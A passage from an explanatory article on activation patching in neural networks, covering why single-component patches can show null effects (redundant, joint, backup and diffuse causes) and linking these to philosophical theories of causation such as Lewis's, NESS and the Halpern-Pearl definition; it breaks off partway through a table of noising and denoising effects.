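# When activation patching finds nothing: redundant and diffuse causes in neural networks

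## How activation patching works and the ways it can find nothing

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behavior. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The researcher then runs the network on a second input and overwrites one or more activations with the saved values. If the answer changes, the overwritten part matters to the behavior. The method is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks.

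Sometimes the network's answer hardly changes, whichever single part the researcher overwrites. Something inside the network is still responsible, because the network computed the answer. The researcher then has to explain why overwriting the parts one at a time didn't reveal it.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, a vector that a stack of layers then updates in turn. Each layer has a set of attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information between positions. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence can bring forward a name from the beginning. The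 MLP works on each position separately and consists of many simple units called neurons.

Heads and MLP layers take the residual stream as input and add their output back into it. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier components (Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran, 2026, *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*). After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top guess for the next token.

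This additive design makes patching easy, because a researcher can replace one term of the sum and let the rest of the network run. It also makes the results hard to interpret. The stream carries earlier outputs past every component, so information can always bypass the one being tested. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) starts its analysis from this fact.

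Here, a component is any unit we can intervene on, usually a head, an MLP layer or a neuron. A site is a component at a given layer and token position.

### One experiment, step by step

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with two prompts about landmarks. In the clean run, the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and answers "Paris", and the researcher stores the activations. In the corrupted run, it receives "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome". The patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one site, such as the output of one attention head at the last token, with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. The model then recomputes everything downstream of that site. If "Paris" becomes more likely, the head's output carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher repeats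 this for other sites, such as each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model used in much of this literature.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Researchers often rescale it:

restored share = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and a patch brings it to 0, restoring half of the gap. But a patch that merely damages the network, so that it no longer favors either city, also brings the difference toward 0. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend looking at the two logits separately.

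The Paris experiment copies clean activations into a corrupted run. This is denoising, and it tests whether a site is enough to restore the behavior. In noising, the researcher copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the behavior needs the site. Ablation is similar to noising but less precise, because it sets the activation to zero or to its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda mostly prefer patching to ablation. Ablation removes all the information the activation carried, including that the text is in English and about a place, while patching from a well-matched second prompt changes only the landmark.

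Noising and denoising can give very different results for the same component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a denoising effect of about 2.6 logits for one head in GPT-2 small, but a noising effect of about 0.3. They attribute the gap to interaction effects, the part of an intervention's effect that depends on the state of other components.

### Why a working part can show no effect

A null result is a patching experiment in which no tested site changes the behavior by more than noise. The size of the noise has to be measured. In *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), a study of how language models learn causal direction, patching three randomly chosen heads reached about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is the full effect, so an effect of 0.3 from three carefully chosen heads would have meant little. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the same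 standard to ablations in an image model, comparing each one with an arbitrary perturbation of equal size at the same place.

Even when the noise is known, a null result can have many causes. In each invented example below, the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

**Either component is enough.** Heads A and B both detect the Eiffel Tower, and a later neuron adds 3 logits for "Paris" if at least one of them fires. If we noise only one head, the other still triggers the neuron and the logit difference stays at 3. If we noise both, it falls to 0. Denoising does reveal the effect of a single head, because restoring A alone in the corrupted run raises the difference from 0 to 3. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and interpretability researchers call it an OR gate.

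Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes a softer version, in which two neurons feed a third whose response flattens out. If either neuron alone yields 2.8 logits and both together yield 3, noising one of them lowers the output by only 0.2. Mueller also concedes that parallel causes in real networks tend to add up rather than make each other redundant, and that nobody had yet documented simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) has since reported a suggestive case in a trained network. Patching one site pushed the output beyond its value in the source run, while ablating the weights at that site left most answers correct, though a backup could also produce that pattern.

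**The answer requires both components.** Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron fires only when both words are present there. Suppose the neuron adds 3 logits. Noising either the head or the token vector for "Peace" removes all 3. Denoising only one of them restores nothing, because the other input still comes from a random word. Denoising the neuron restores all 3, since its clean activation already reflects both inputs. A denoising sweep would therefore find the neuron but miss the head and the token vector.

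Activation patching can miss a head's effect when one head backs up another, a situation called preemption. Suppose head A normally adds 3 logits, and head B, in a later layer, adds nothing unless A's contribution is missing from an otherwise clean run, in which case B adds 3. Noising A leaves the logit difference at 3 because B compensates. Noising B also changes nothing, because its activation is 0 in both runs. Denoising reveals A but not B, since copying B's clean activation of 0 restores nothing. Only noising A and B together exposes B. Real backups, such as those researchers have found in GPT-2, tend to be incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement of about 70% compensation, which in this example would leave a visible drop of 0.9 logits when A is noised.

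**Many components add a little each.** If one hundred components each contribute 0.03 logits to a total of 3, noising one leaves 2.97 and denoising one restores 0.03, so each patch shows about 1% of the effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call such a sum an ADDER gate. They show that noising and denoising each recover all of an ADDER gate, although noising misses part of an OR gate and denoising misses part of an AND gate. Either method should therefore detect diffuse causes in principle, but in practice researchers apply a cutoff. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its effect is two standard deviations from the mean effect of all heads. If the hundred equal contributors are the components under test, each has exactly the mean effect, so none stands out.

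**Two routes cancel.** Another part of the network contributes 3 logits to the output. Component C adds 2 more directly, and a later component D reads C and subtracts 2. Noising C removes both contributions, so the total stays at 3 even though C affects the output through both routes. Only intervening on one route at a time can separate the two effects.

**The patch is in the wrong place.** Suppose the information about the landmark sits at the word "Tower" until layer 20 and at the last token afterwards. Patching the residual stream at "Tower" would then shift the output by 3 logits at layer 5 and by 0 at layer 25. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) found that the position where a patch works moves from the subject of the sentence to the final token between early and late layers. Patching the wrong unit can also have no effect, as when a researcher swaps neurons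 one by one but the signal is a pattern across hundreds of them.

| Pattern | Noising one site | Denoising one site | Noising all of them jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components, either suffices | nothing | full effect | full effect |
| Two components, the answer requires both | full effect | nothing | full effect |
| Main component A with a complete, silent backup B | nothing for A or B | full effect for A, nothing for B | full effect |
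| 100 components adding 0.03 logits each | about 1% | about 1% | full effect |
| One component whose two routes cancel | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Wrong unit or position | nothing | nothing | nothing, until the set covers the signal |
| Patch that never took effect | nothing | nothing | nothing |

Patching in both directions takes little compute and distinguishes the top two rows. The bottom three rows are harder to interpret because a real mechanism and a programming error produce the same row of null results.

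### Nulls that come from a failed experiment

Activation patching may miss an effect because the measure is too coarse. If noising a head cuts the logit difference from 3 to 1, the model still ranks the right answer first, so accuracy stays the same even though the logit difference has fallen by two thirds. Heimersheim and Nanda warn against all-or-nothing measures like accuracy in exploratory work, where many parts typically contribute and no single one determines the outcome. They suggest computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when they give different results.

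Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also hide components that lower the score of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda studied GPT-2 small on sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Two of the model's heads lower the score of the right name. In the corrupted run that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and one of the two heads went undetected. Measuring the logit difference instead revealed both. For broad behaviors, even the logit difference may be too narrow. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that the score of one token can't establish whether a model is following an instruction.

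Patching can miss a component when the prompts are badly matched, because it can only trace what differs between the two runs. A researcher who patches between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that handle the two people, but not one that recognizes political leaders in general, even if the answer depends on it. On the John and Mary task, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three heads that copy the right name into the output when they changed only the second "John". When they changed the other two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small variations for exploring and a wide range of prompts for confirming a proposed circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections said to carry out the behavior.

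Patching can also find nothing because the code wrote to the wrong tensor or a later step overwrote the change. Controls catch some of these errors. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) checks that patching nothing reproduces the original probability exactly, which shows that the setup adds no effect of its own. A positive control checks that a patch that should have an effect does have one. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) treats a model's patching results as confirmed only if a control called identity recovery reaches 80%. Phi-3.5 reached 100% and Llama-3-8B reached 90%. Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral stayed below 70%, so their results count only as exploratory, and a flat curve from any of them would be weak evidence of anything.

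*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports a null result that raises several of these doubts. The researchers patched single layers in three models to find where a model recovers the correct token after a wrong one. In LLaMA-2 13B, the mean effect was about zero at every depth and for every type of question. In Mistral 7B, it was small and erratic. In StableLM-2 1.6B, patching any layer, even the earliest, appeared to restore the answer completely. The same happened on the control questions, which made the result no more informative than zero effect at every layer, so the researchers left that model out of their causal conclusion. They do not claim that processing in the other two models is distributed. They write that distinguishing distributed processing from a local cause their protocol missed would require patching several consecutive layers at once, intervening on directions,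 and resampling activations from other inputs.

### Two misreadings

Many accounts of the method are less careful. Anderson and colleagues write that a component with a near-zero effect is not on a causal path to the output difference. But they define patching as noising, which cannot detect the individual parts of an OR gate. Head A in the either-suffices example is on a causal path and still scores zero. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents interpretability tools to non-experts, describes denoising and says that an unchanged output means the information "was encoded elsewhere". This is wrong for the AND gate, where the patched activation holds the right information but has no effect without its partner. Each rule fails for the structure that its direction of patching cannot detect. Someone trying to remove a behavior could therefore rule out a component that contributes to it, remove the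 others, and find the behavior still there.

A sweep of null results does not show that a behavior has no mechanism. If prompts A and B have the same length, we can run the model on B and replace the whole residual stream after some layer, at every position, with the one from A. The later layers then compute exactly what they computed on A, so the model gives A's output. Some set of sites therefore always carries the full effect, but a null result doesn't establish how small that set can be.

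### Components, directions and positions

A behavior is localizable if a researcher can change it selectively and predictably by intervening on a small set of components, directions or token positions. Whether it is localizable to one of these does not determine whether it is localizable to the others.

An effect spread across many components can still lie along a single direction, meaning one vector in the space of possible activations. In the example of a hundred components that contribute 0.03 logits each, no small set of components controls the output. But if all hundred add their contributions to the residual stream along the same direction, replacing the stream's value along that direction after the last of them changes the output by the full 3 logits at once.

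A cause can also be spread over several token positions. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gave five models definitions that override a word's usual meaning, and patched the residual stream at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning, and the later query. Patching all three together restored the behavior almost fully or better in every model, and restored more than any patch of one or two positions. A researcher who patched only single tokens would have underestimated this cause, even though it occupies only three positions.

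Repairing one example with a patch also does not localize the cause. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) repaired individual failures by choosing a separate patch for each experimental condition, but the repairs did not share a location. With one site and layer fixed for each model, the patch beat the strongest control at the same position in 17 of 39 conditions, and the strongest control at any site or layer in only 7.

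## What theories of causation say when several causes are each enough

Noising one component and watching the output is a version of what lawyers call the but-for test. David Lewis built a theory of causation on this test in 1973, in which an event E depends on an event C if E would not have occurred without C. The test fails when an effect has more than one sufficient cause, and philosophers' attempts to repair it correspond fairly closely to the experiments a researcher can run after a null result.

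### Two rocks and a bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would shatter it. Suppose first that the rocks hit at the same moment. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, so by the but-for test neither throw is a cause. Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the broken glass. The shattering still doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

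In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) regarded only the second failure as a serious objection. He thought that when the rocks hit together, we have no settled opinion on whether each throw is a cause or only the pair is, so we can't use that case to decide between theories. But we are sure that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't when her rock hits first. Lewis called her throw the preempting cause and Billy's the preempted alternative, or backup.

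Lewis's 1973 theory could already handle some cases of preemption, because it counts C as a cause of E if a chain of events leads from C to E and each event depends on the one before. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) illustrates such a case with a diagram from the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall. Neuron C fires and sets off D, which sets off E. C also inhibits B, through which neuron A would otherwise have set off E. E therefore doesn't depend on C. But E does depend on D, because C has already silenced B by the time D fires, and D depends on C. The chain makes C a cause of E. Likewise, in a neural network, if noising an early component has no effect, noising a later one that carries its signal may still have a large effect, provided it is too late for the backup to respond.

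Chains don't help with the rocks, because if Suzy's rock vanished at any point, Billy's would still be on course, so the shattering depends on no stage of her rock's flight. Paul proposed to count C as a cause if, without C, the effect would have occurred later or not at all. Suzy's throw passes this test because it hastened the shattering. Lewis extended the idea to cover how an effect occurs as well as when, and then to cover any change to the cause, not only its removal. On his final account, C influences E if a substantial range of alterations to C would have produced a range of alterations to E, and C causes E if a chain of such influence connects them. He compared this to finding out how a complicated machine works by wiggling one part after another and seeing what else wiggles.

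If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or thrown earlier, the bottle would have shattered differently, but changing Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. The account also handles a case that Lewis called trumping, in which a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who obey the higher rank. The soldiers would have retreated if the major had shouted "Retreat!", but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing, so only the major's order is a cause.

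This suggests that patching experiments should measure how the output changes as well as whether the answer stays the same, and should try more than one replacement value. In the earlier example of head A and its silent backup B, removing A changes nothing, but doubling A's output raises the logit difference from 3 to 6, because B responds only when A's contribution is lost. Varying a head's output can also miss a cause. If a later neuron adds a fixed 3 logits whenever at least one of two heads fires, making either head fire harder has no effect.

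Lewis also had to deal with causes that make very little difference, such as the tiny gravitational pull of Billy's rock on Suzy's, which slightly alters the shattering. He replied that we can ignore such differences when another cause makes a much larger one, and that if Billy's throw mattered about as much as Suzy's, we should call it a joint cause. In effect, he accepted that influence comes in degrees. Researchers who set a cutoff for patching effects accept this too, since nearly every component moves the logits a little.

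Lewis's influence account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls a fairly radical revision, did not settle the debate. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, compares counterexamples by Jonathan Schaffer and by Hall and finds Hall's more convincing, because it contains no chain of stepwise influence that could save Lewis's theory. Paul and Hall concluded in their 2013 survey, as Vervoort and Nikolaev quote them, that there was "no reasonably successful reduction of the causal relation". Vervoort and Nikolaev have since proposed a definition that fits the 25 diagrams in their own test, though they don't extend it to every scenario in the literature.

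### Causes as members of a sufficient set

A second tradition starts from what is enough for an effect. J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. Suzy's throw alone isn't enough to break the bottle, since the bottle also has to be in the way. Together these conditions are enough, and the throw is a necessary part of them.

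The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a similar test for court cases, known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As Halpern (2014) states it in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, A is a cause of B if some set of events that all occurred was sufficient for B but would not have been sufficient without A. When the two rocks hit at the same time, each throw belongs to a sufficient set that doesn't include the other, so both are causes.

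Preemption is harder. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking seem to form a sufficient set for her death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright replied that the set must also include Pamela's being alive when the poison took effect, and she wasn't. Halpern objects that the extra condition adds nothing to sufficiency. If Pamela drinks the poisoned tea, either she is alive when the poison acts and it kills her, or she is already dead. He argues that the problem arises because the test never defines "sufficient". *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) had already given a formal version of the test and conditions under which it agrees with his own definition of causation.

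Researchers can run a similar test experimentally with denoising. They denoise a set of sites, check that the behavior returns, and then leave out one site to see whether the rest are still enough. Claire's poison is less of a problem here, because denoising an idle backup does not restore the behavior.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl put the but-for test into a mathematical model. They describe a situation with variables and structural equations, which determine each variable's value from the values of others. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant and solve the remaining equations again. A neural network fits this format unusually well, because its activations are the variables, its computations are the equations, and a patch is an intervention.

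Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005 after a counterexample. Both versions let us test a candidate cause in an imagined situation where other variables have values they never had. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, we can suppose that Billy didn't throw, and then whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw. A further condition limits these suppositions so that Billy's throw doesn't count as a cause when his rock arrives after Suzy's has broken the bottle.

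Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, replaced this machinery with a stricter rule. Other variables may be frozen, but only at the values they actually had. A set of variables X with values x is a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. X had the values x, and the outcome occurred.
2. There are alternative values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had taken the values x′ while W kept its actual values.
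3. No smaller part of X satisfies the first two conditions.

If W is empty and X is a single variable, this is the but-for test.

Consider first the case where the rocks hit together. ST equals 1 if Suzy throws, BT equals 1 if Billy throws, and the bottle shatters if at least one of them is 1. If we set ST to 0, the bottle still shatters, whether or not we freeze BT at 1, and the same holds for Billy's throw. If we set both to 0, the bottle stays intact. Under the definition, the cause is therefore the pair of throws, and Halpern calls each throw part of a cause. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each throw is a cause by itself. The newer version has the advantage of distinguishing this case from one where it takes both rocks to break the bottle, since each throw would then be a cause by itself.

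When Suzy's rock arrives first, the model needs two more variables. SH records whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH whether Billy's does:

- SH = 1 if ST = 1
- BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0
- the bottle shatters if SH = 1 or BH = 1

Both threw, but only Suzy's rock hit the bottle, so SH was 1 and BH was 0. If we freeze BH at 0 and set ST to 0, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Setting BT to 0 never saves the bottle, whatever we freeze, because Suzy's rock still hits it. Removing both throws would save it, but the pair fails the third condition because Suzy's throw alone meets the first two, so Billy's throw is neither a cause nor part of one.

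Freezing BH gives this result because it stops the backup from reacting to the loss of the main cause. The same method works for heads A and B. Noising A while holding B at the 0 it wrote in the clean run reduces the logit difference from 3 to 0.

Freezing can also count something as a cause when we may not want it to. Halpern discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, which he would not have done without the antidote, and the victim survives. If we freeze the poisoning and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though it only neutralized a danger that it had led to. To avoid this, Halpern disregards imagined situations that are less normal than what happened.

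The earlier example of two cancelling routes has the same structure. C adds 2 logits and D cancels them. Noising C while freezing D lowers the total from 3 to 1, so C is a cause of the total being 3. This result is useful to someone mapping the network's connections, but it would mislead someone who wants to predict the effect of deleting C, since deleting C doesn't change the behavior.

Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which variables the causal model includes. Halpern gives the example of a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match would each have caused alone. As with the two rocks, each is only part of a cause. He then adds variables for whether the fire started from lightning only, from the match only, or from both. If we hold the first two at their actual value of 0, removing the lightning prevents the fire, so the lightning is now a cause by itself. In a transformer,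 two heads might be parts of a joint cause when we treat heads as the units, but separate causes once we include neurons that respond differently to one head and to both. Researchers who report that a behavior is overdetermined should therefore state which units they tested.

### What each theory suggests doing in a network

| Theory | Rocks hit together | Suzy's rock hits first | Similar experiment |
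|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | neither is a cause | neither is a cause | Noise one site |
| Lewis's chains | neither is a cause | neither is a cause | Noise, one by one, the components that carry the signal onward |
| Lewis's influence | both are causes | Suzy | Patch one site with many different values and record the logits |
| NESS | both are causes | Suzy, and Billy too if "sufficient" is read loosely | Denoise a set, then leave out one member |
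| Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | each is a cause | Suzy | Noise one site after changing others |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 | the pair is the cause | Suzy | Noise a site or a set while freezing other sites at their clean values |

If a cause is a set of components, testing it requires a joint intervention, in which the researcher patches all of them in the same run. Path patching changes what one component sends along a chosen route and freezes backups by holding the other routes fixed.

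Under the second condition of the 2015 definition, a component is a cause if some alternative value and some choice of frozen variables together make the outcome fail. An ordinary noising run tries one alternative value, taken from one corrupted prompt, and freezes nothing. It can show that a component is a cause, but a single null result excludes little because nearly all the other combinations remain untested. The definition also concerns actual causation, meaning what caused one particular event, which Halpern contrasts with general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". A patch on one pair of prompts gives evidence about a particular event, while a claim about a model's circuit for a task is general and needs many prompts.

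### Half a dose of poison

Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, argues that the 2015 definition distinguishes redundant causes from preempted ones incorrectly. Suppose Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and he dies. Each could have given any amount. Under that definition, Julie's act is a cause because Bob would have survived without her dose. Jane's act isn't even part of a cause, because Julie's act is enough by itself and the pair is therefore not minimal.

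Dyrkolbotn finds this hard to defend, since Jane's poison was in Bob's body and nothing blocked it. He also shows that her status changes for odd reasons. If Julie's only options had been a half dose and a whole dose, Jane would have been part of a cause. Jane would also have been part of a cause if Julie were replaced by two people who each gave 99% of a dose, even though Jane's share of the total would then be smaller.

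Dyrkolbotn traces the problem to the third condition, minimality, for which he has seen no independent justification. In its place he proposes the principle that preemption requires proof: we should dismiss a possible cause as preempted only if some other variable, not itself a cause, shows that something blocked it. We can dismiss Billy's throw because his rock didn't hit the bottle, but no such variable shows that Jane's poison was blocked. Dyrkolbotn knew of no widely accepted theory in the Halpern-Pearl framework that satisfies the principle. He offers it as a constraint on future definitions and doesn't give a finished definition himself.

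Researchers run into Jane's case when they look for the smallest circuit. Suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 1, and one head supplies 1 while another supplies 0.5. Noising the larger head switches the neuron off, so a search for a minimal set would return that head alone. But the smaller head still contributes, and if another component supplies 0.5, the neuron will fire again even with the larger head noised. Dyrkolbotn's standard of proof is easy to meet in a network because we can check in the clean run whether a suspected backup wrote anything.

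His other objection applies to freezing. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because of a situation in which she doesn't throw and Billy throws but misses. That situation is impossible in the rock model, since the equations make Billy's aim perfect. Path patching can likewise put a network in a state that no prompt would produce, so the result shows how the parts connect but may not show how the model would behave in use.

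### Responsibility when the cause is diffuse

A cause made up of many small contributions needs a measure of degree. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, supply one, based on the 2001 definition. Let k be the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depends on this one. Then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

and a variable that isn't a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and each of the six voters has degree 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others must switch before a single vote decides the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. At 1001–0 it would be 1/501. Chockler and Halpern remark that in the 11–0 case people tend to call the cause "diffuse".

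Under the 2015 definition, any six of the eleven voters form a cause, because if those six had switched, the other candidate would have won 6–5. There are therefore 462 overlapping causes. Similarly, when a behavior has a diffuse cause, many different sets of components each count as a cause, so a researcher who finds one set that controls the behavior has not shown that it is the only one.

If we count the behavior as present while the logit difference is above 1.5, each of the hundred components that add 0.03 logits has a degree of responsibility of 1/50, because forty-nine others must be removed before removing that one eliminates the behavior. Removing any fifty components would eliminate it, and there are about 10^29 such sets. The degree of responsibility depends heavily on the threshold. If we required more than 2.9 logits, removing four components would be enough, and each would have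 degree 1/4. A degree of responsibility therefore means little unless the researcher also states the threshold.

Chockler and Halpern also point out that a system tolerates faults well if no component has a high degree of responsibility for its success. If each of three states would satisfy a requirement by itself, each has degree 1/3 and the system survives the loss of any two. The degree also shows how many components someone must change to remove an unwanted behavior from a model, since a component with degree 1/(k + 1) affects the behavior only once at least k others have changed.

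The measure has known weaknesses. It depends on which situations we allow. When Suzy's rock hits first, her degree is 1 if we may hold Billy's miss fixed, but 1/2 if we rule that situation out as unreasonable, because we then have to suppose that Billy didn't throw. The formula also ignores how much each contributor adds. Halpern imagines one voter with 1,000 votes and another with a single vote, both supporting the winner. If the first can split his votes, the second has degree 1/2, because some split would make that single vote decisive. Activations can take intermediate values too, so a head worth 0.01 logits could score as high as 1/2. Restricting each component to its clean and corrupted values prevents this. Halpern calls the definition naive and mentions alternatives, including weights for the variables and a degree of 1/2^k, which falls faster as more changes are needed. Even so,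 *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* cites evidence that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people assign responsibility.

That 2016 work also distinguishes blame from responsibility, defining blame as the average degree of responsibility over the situations an agent considers possible. A researcher who isn't sure how a network is wired could similarly average over the candidate wirings. If two heads are equally likely to be redundant or both required, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second, for an average of 3/4.

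### The cost of deciding

Even with complete knowledge of the equations, finding actual causes can be slow. Halpern proves that under the 2015 definition, deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete. Given the right variables to freeze and the right alternative value, we can confirm that the variable is a cause by solving the equations once. But unless P = NP, no algorithm finds them quickly in every model. Deciding whether a set of variables is a cause is harder, because we must also show that no smaller part of the set would be enough. That problem is complete for the class D₁ᵖ, which combines an NP question with one that requires proving no solution exists.

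The older definitions are harder to apply computationally. Under the 2001 version, the single-variable question is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP, where even checking a proposed answer can be hard. Chockler and Halpern show that computing a degree of responsibility takes a modest number of queries to a solver for such problems, or to an NP solver if every variable is either on or off. These results describe the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier. But they rule out a general shortcut, and GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone have about 2 × 10^43 subsets, too many to check one by one.

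### Mueller's case that interpretability inherits the problem

Mueller argues that interpretability researchers have adopted the counterfactual theory of causation along with two of its known faults. The theory can miss redundant causes, and dependence doesn't always carry through a chain of causes. In an example he takes from Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it too.

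Lewis's account, which defines causation by chains of dependence, would make the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. Under the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition it isn't one, because removing the boulder never kills the hiker, whichever other variables we hold fixed at their actual values. Similarly, in the network with cancelling routes, noising C changes D and noising D changes the output, but noising C does not change the output.

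Mueller cites conditions from Halpern under which dependence does carry over from A through B to C. For example, it does if A can bring about every value of B and B lies on every causal path from A to C. He thinks neither condition is likely to hold for single neurons or heads, because many other units also affect B and the number of paths around it grows exponentially with the number of layers. The exception is a bottleneck that all the information must pass through, such as the entire residual stream, but that is too coarse a unit to explain much.

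Mueller shows the practical effect in Pythia 70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had mapped how the model continues numbered lists as a circuit of features, which are directions meant to represent single concepts. Their circuit contained a layer-3 feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller reran the method with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output, and found a chain of features for specific numbers in the first layer, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. The original search had missed these steps because it looked only for effects on the final answer. However, including every local dependence soon makes the graph too large to read. Mueller's new circuit also contained features for numbered citations, which may reflect the prompts more than the task.

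Mueller classifies the backup heads that others have found in language models as a case of preemption. He writes that ablation would reveal the main cause but miss the backup until the main cause is removed. This is true only if the backup makes up for just part of the main cause's effect, whereas Billy's rock and head B would make up for all of it.

Mueller answers two objections. The first is that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many combinations to test. He replies that some kinds of behavior may be encoded more redundantly than others. The missed components would then be a biased sample, and whole types of mechanism could stay hidden. This is the more worrying possibility for safety research, though he offers no evidence about which behaviors might be encoded more redundantly.

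The second objection is that rocks and bottles are all-or-nothing, whereas networks are continuous, so partial causes should show up as partial effects. Mueller grants that continuous measures help. But one neuron can strongly affect a second, and the second can strongly affect the output, while the first has almost no effect on the output. Researchers also usually apply a cutoff to decide which components to report as part of the circuit, and this brings back the all-or-nothing problem.

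He conceded that nobody had yet documented simultaneous overdetermination (the case of two rocks hitting together) in a large language model, which weakens the argument more than either objection does. In 2024 it was still mainly a theoretical risk, and he could not say where it was most likely to arise.

Mueller decides to keep the counterfactual approach after considering whether to drop it. He notes that rival theories often exist because counterfactuals are hard to observe in fields such as medicine, whereas in a neural network we can intervene on anything. He recommends activating components where they are normally inactive as well as ablating them where they are active. He also recommends searching greedily over sets of components, since testing every combination is infeasible. Finally, he suggests building small networks that deliberately include overdetermination, preemption and non-transitive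 dependence, so that researchers can check which methods recover the known causes.

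## What single-component patching measures: formal results and built networks

Noising and denoising the same component can give very different results, as with the GPT-2 head whose effects were about 0.3 and 2.6 logits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derived an exact formula for the difference using causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that splits a treatment's effect into parts that travel by different routes.

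### Noising, denoising and the difference between them

Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, and M(a) the activation of component M on the clean prompt. Y is the output, usually the logit difference. Testing M in both directions takes four runs:

- Y(a), the clean run
- Y(a′), the corrupted run
- Y(a′, M(a)), the corrupted run with M's clean activation (denoising)
- Y(a, M(a′)), the clean run with M's corrupted activation (noising)

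The two effects are then:

denoising effect = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

noising effect = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, or PIE. Subtracting it from the noising effect leaves an interaction term, INT:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

noising effect = PIE + INT

Both effects compare M's clean value with its corrupted value. They differ only in the prompt the rest of the network is processing, which is clean in noising and corrupted in denoising. INT is therefore the extra effect M has when the rest of the network is processing the clean prompt rather than the corrupted one.

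The table below applies the formula to the structures from the first section and to a new one, a neuron that fires when at least two of three heads are active. The output is scaled to 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Component tested | Denoised output | Noised output | PIE | INT | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two heads, either suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
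| One of two heads, both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
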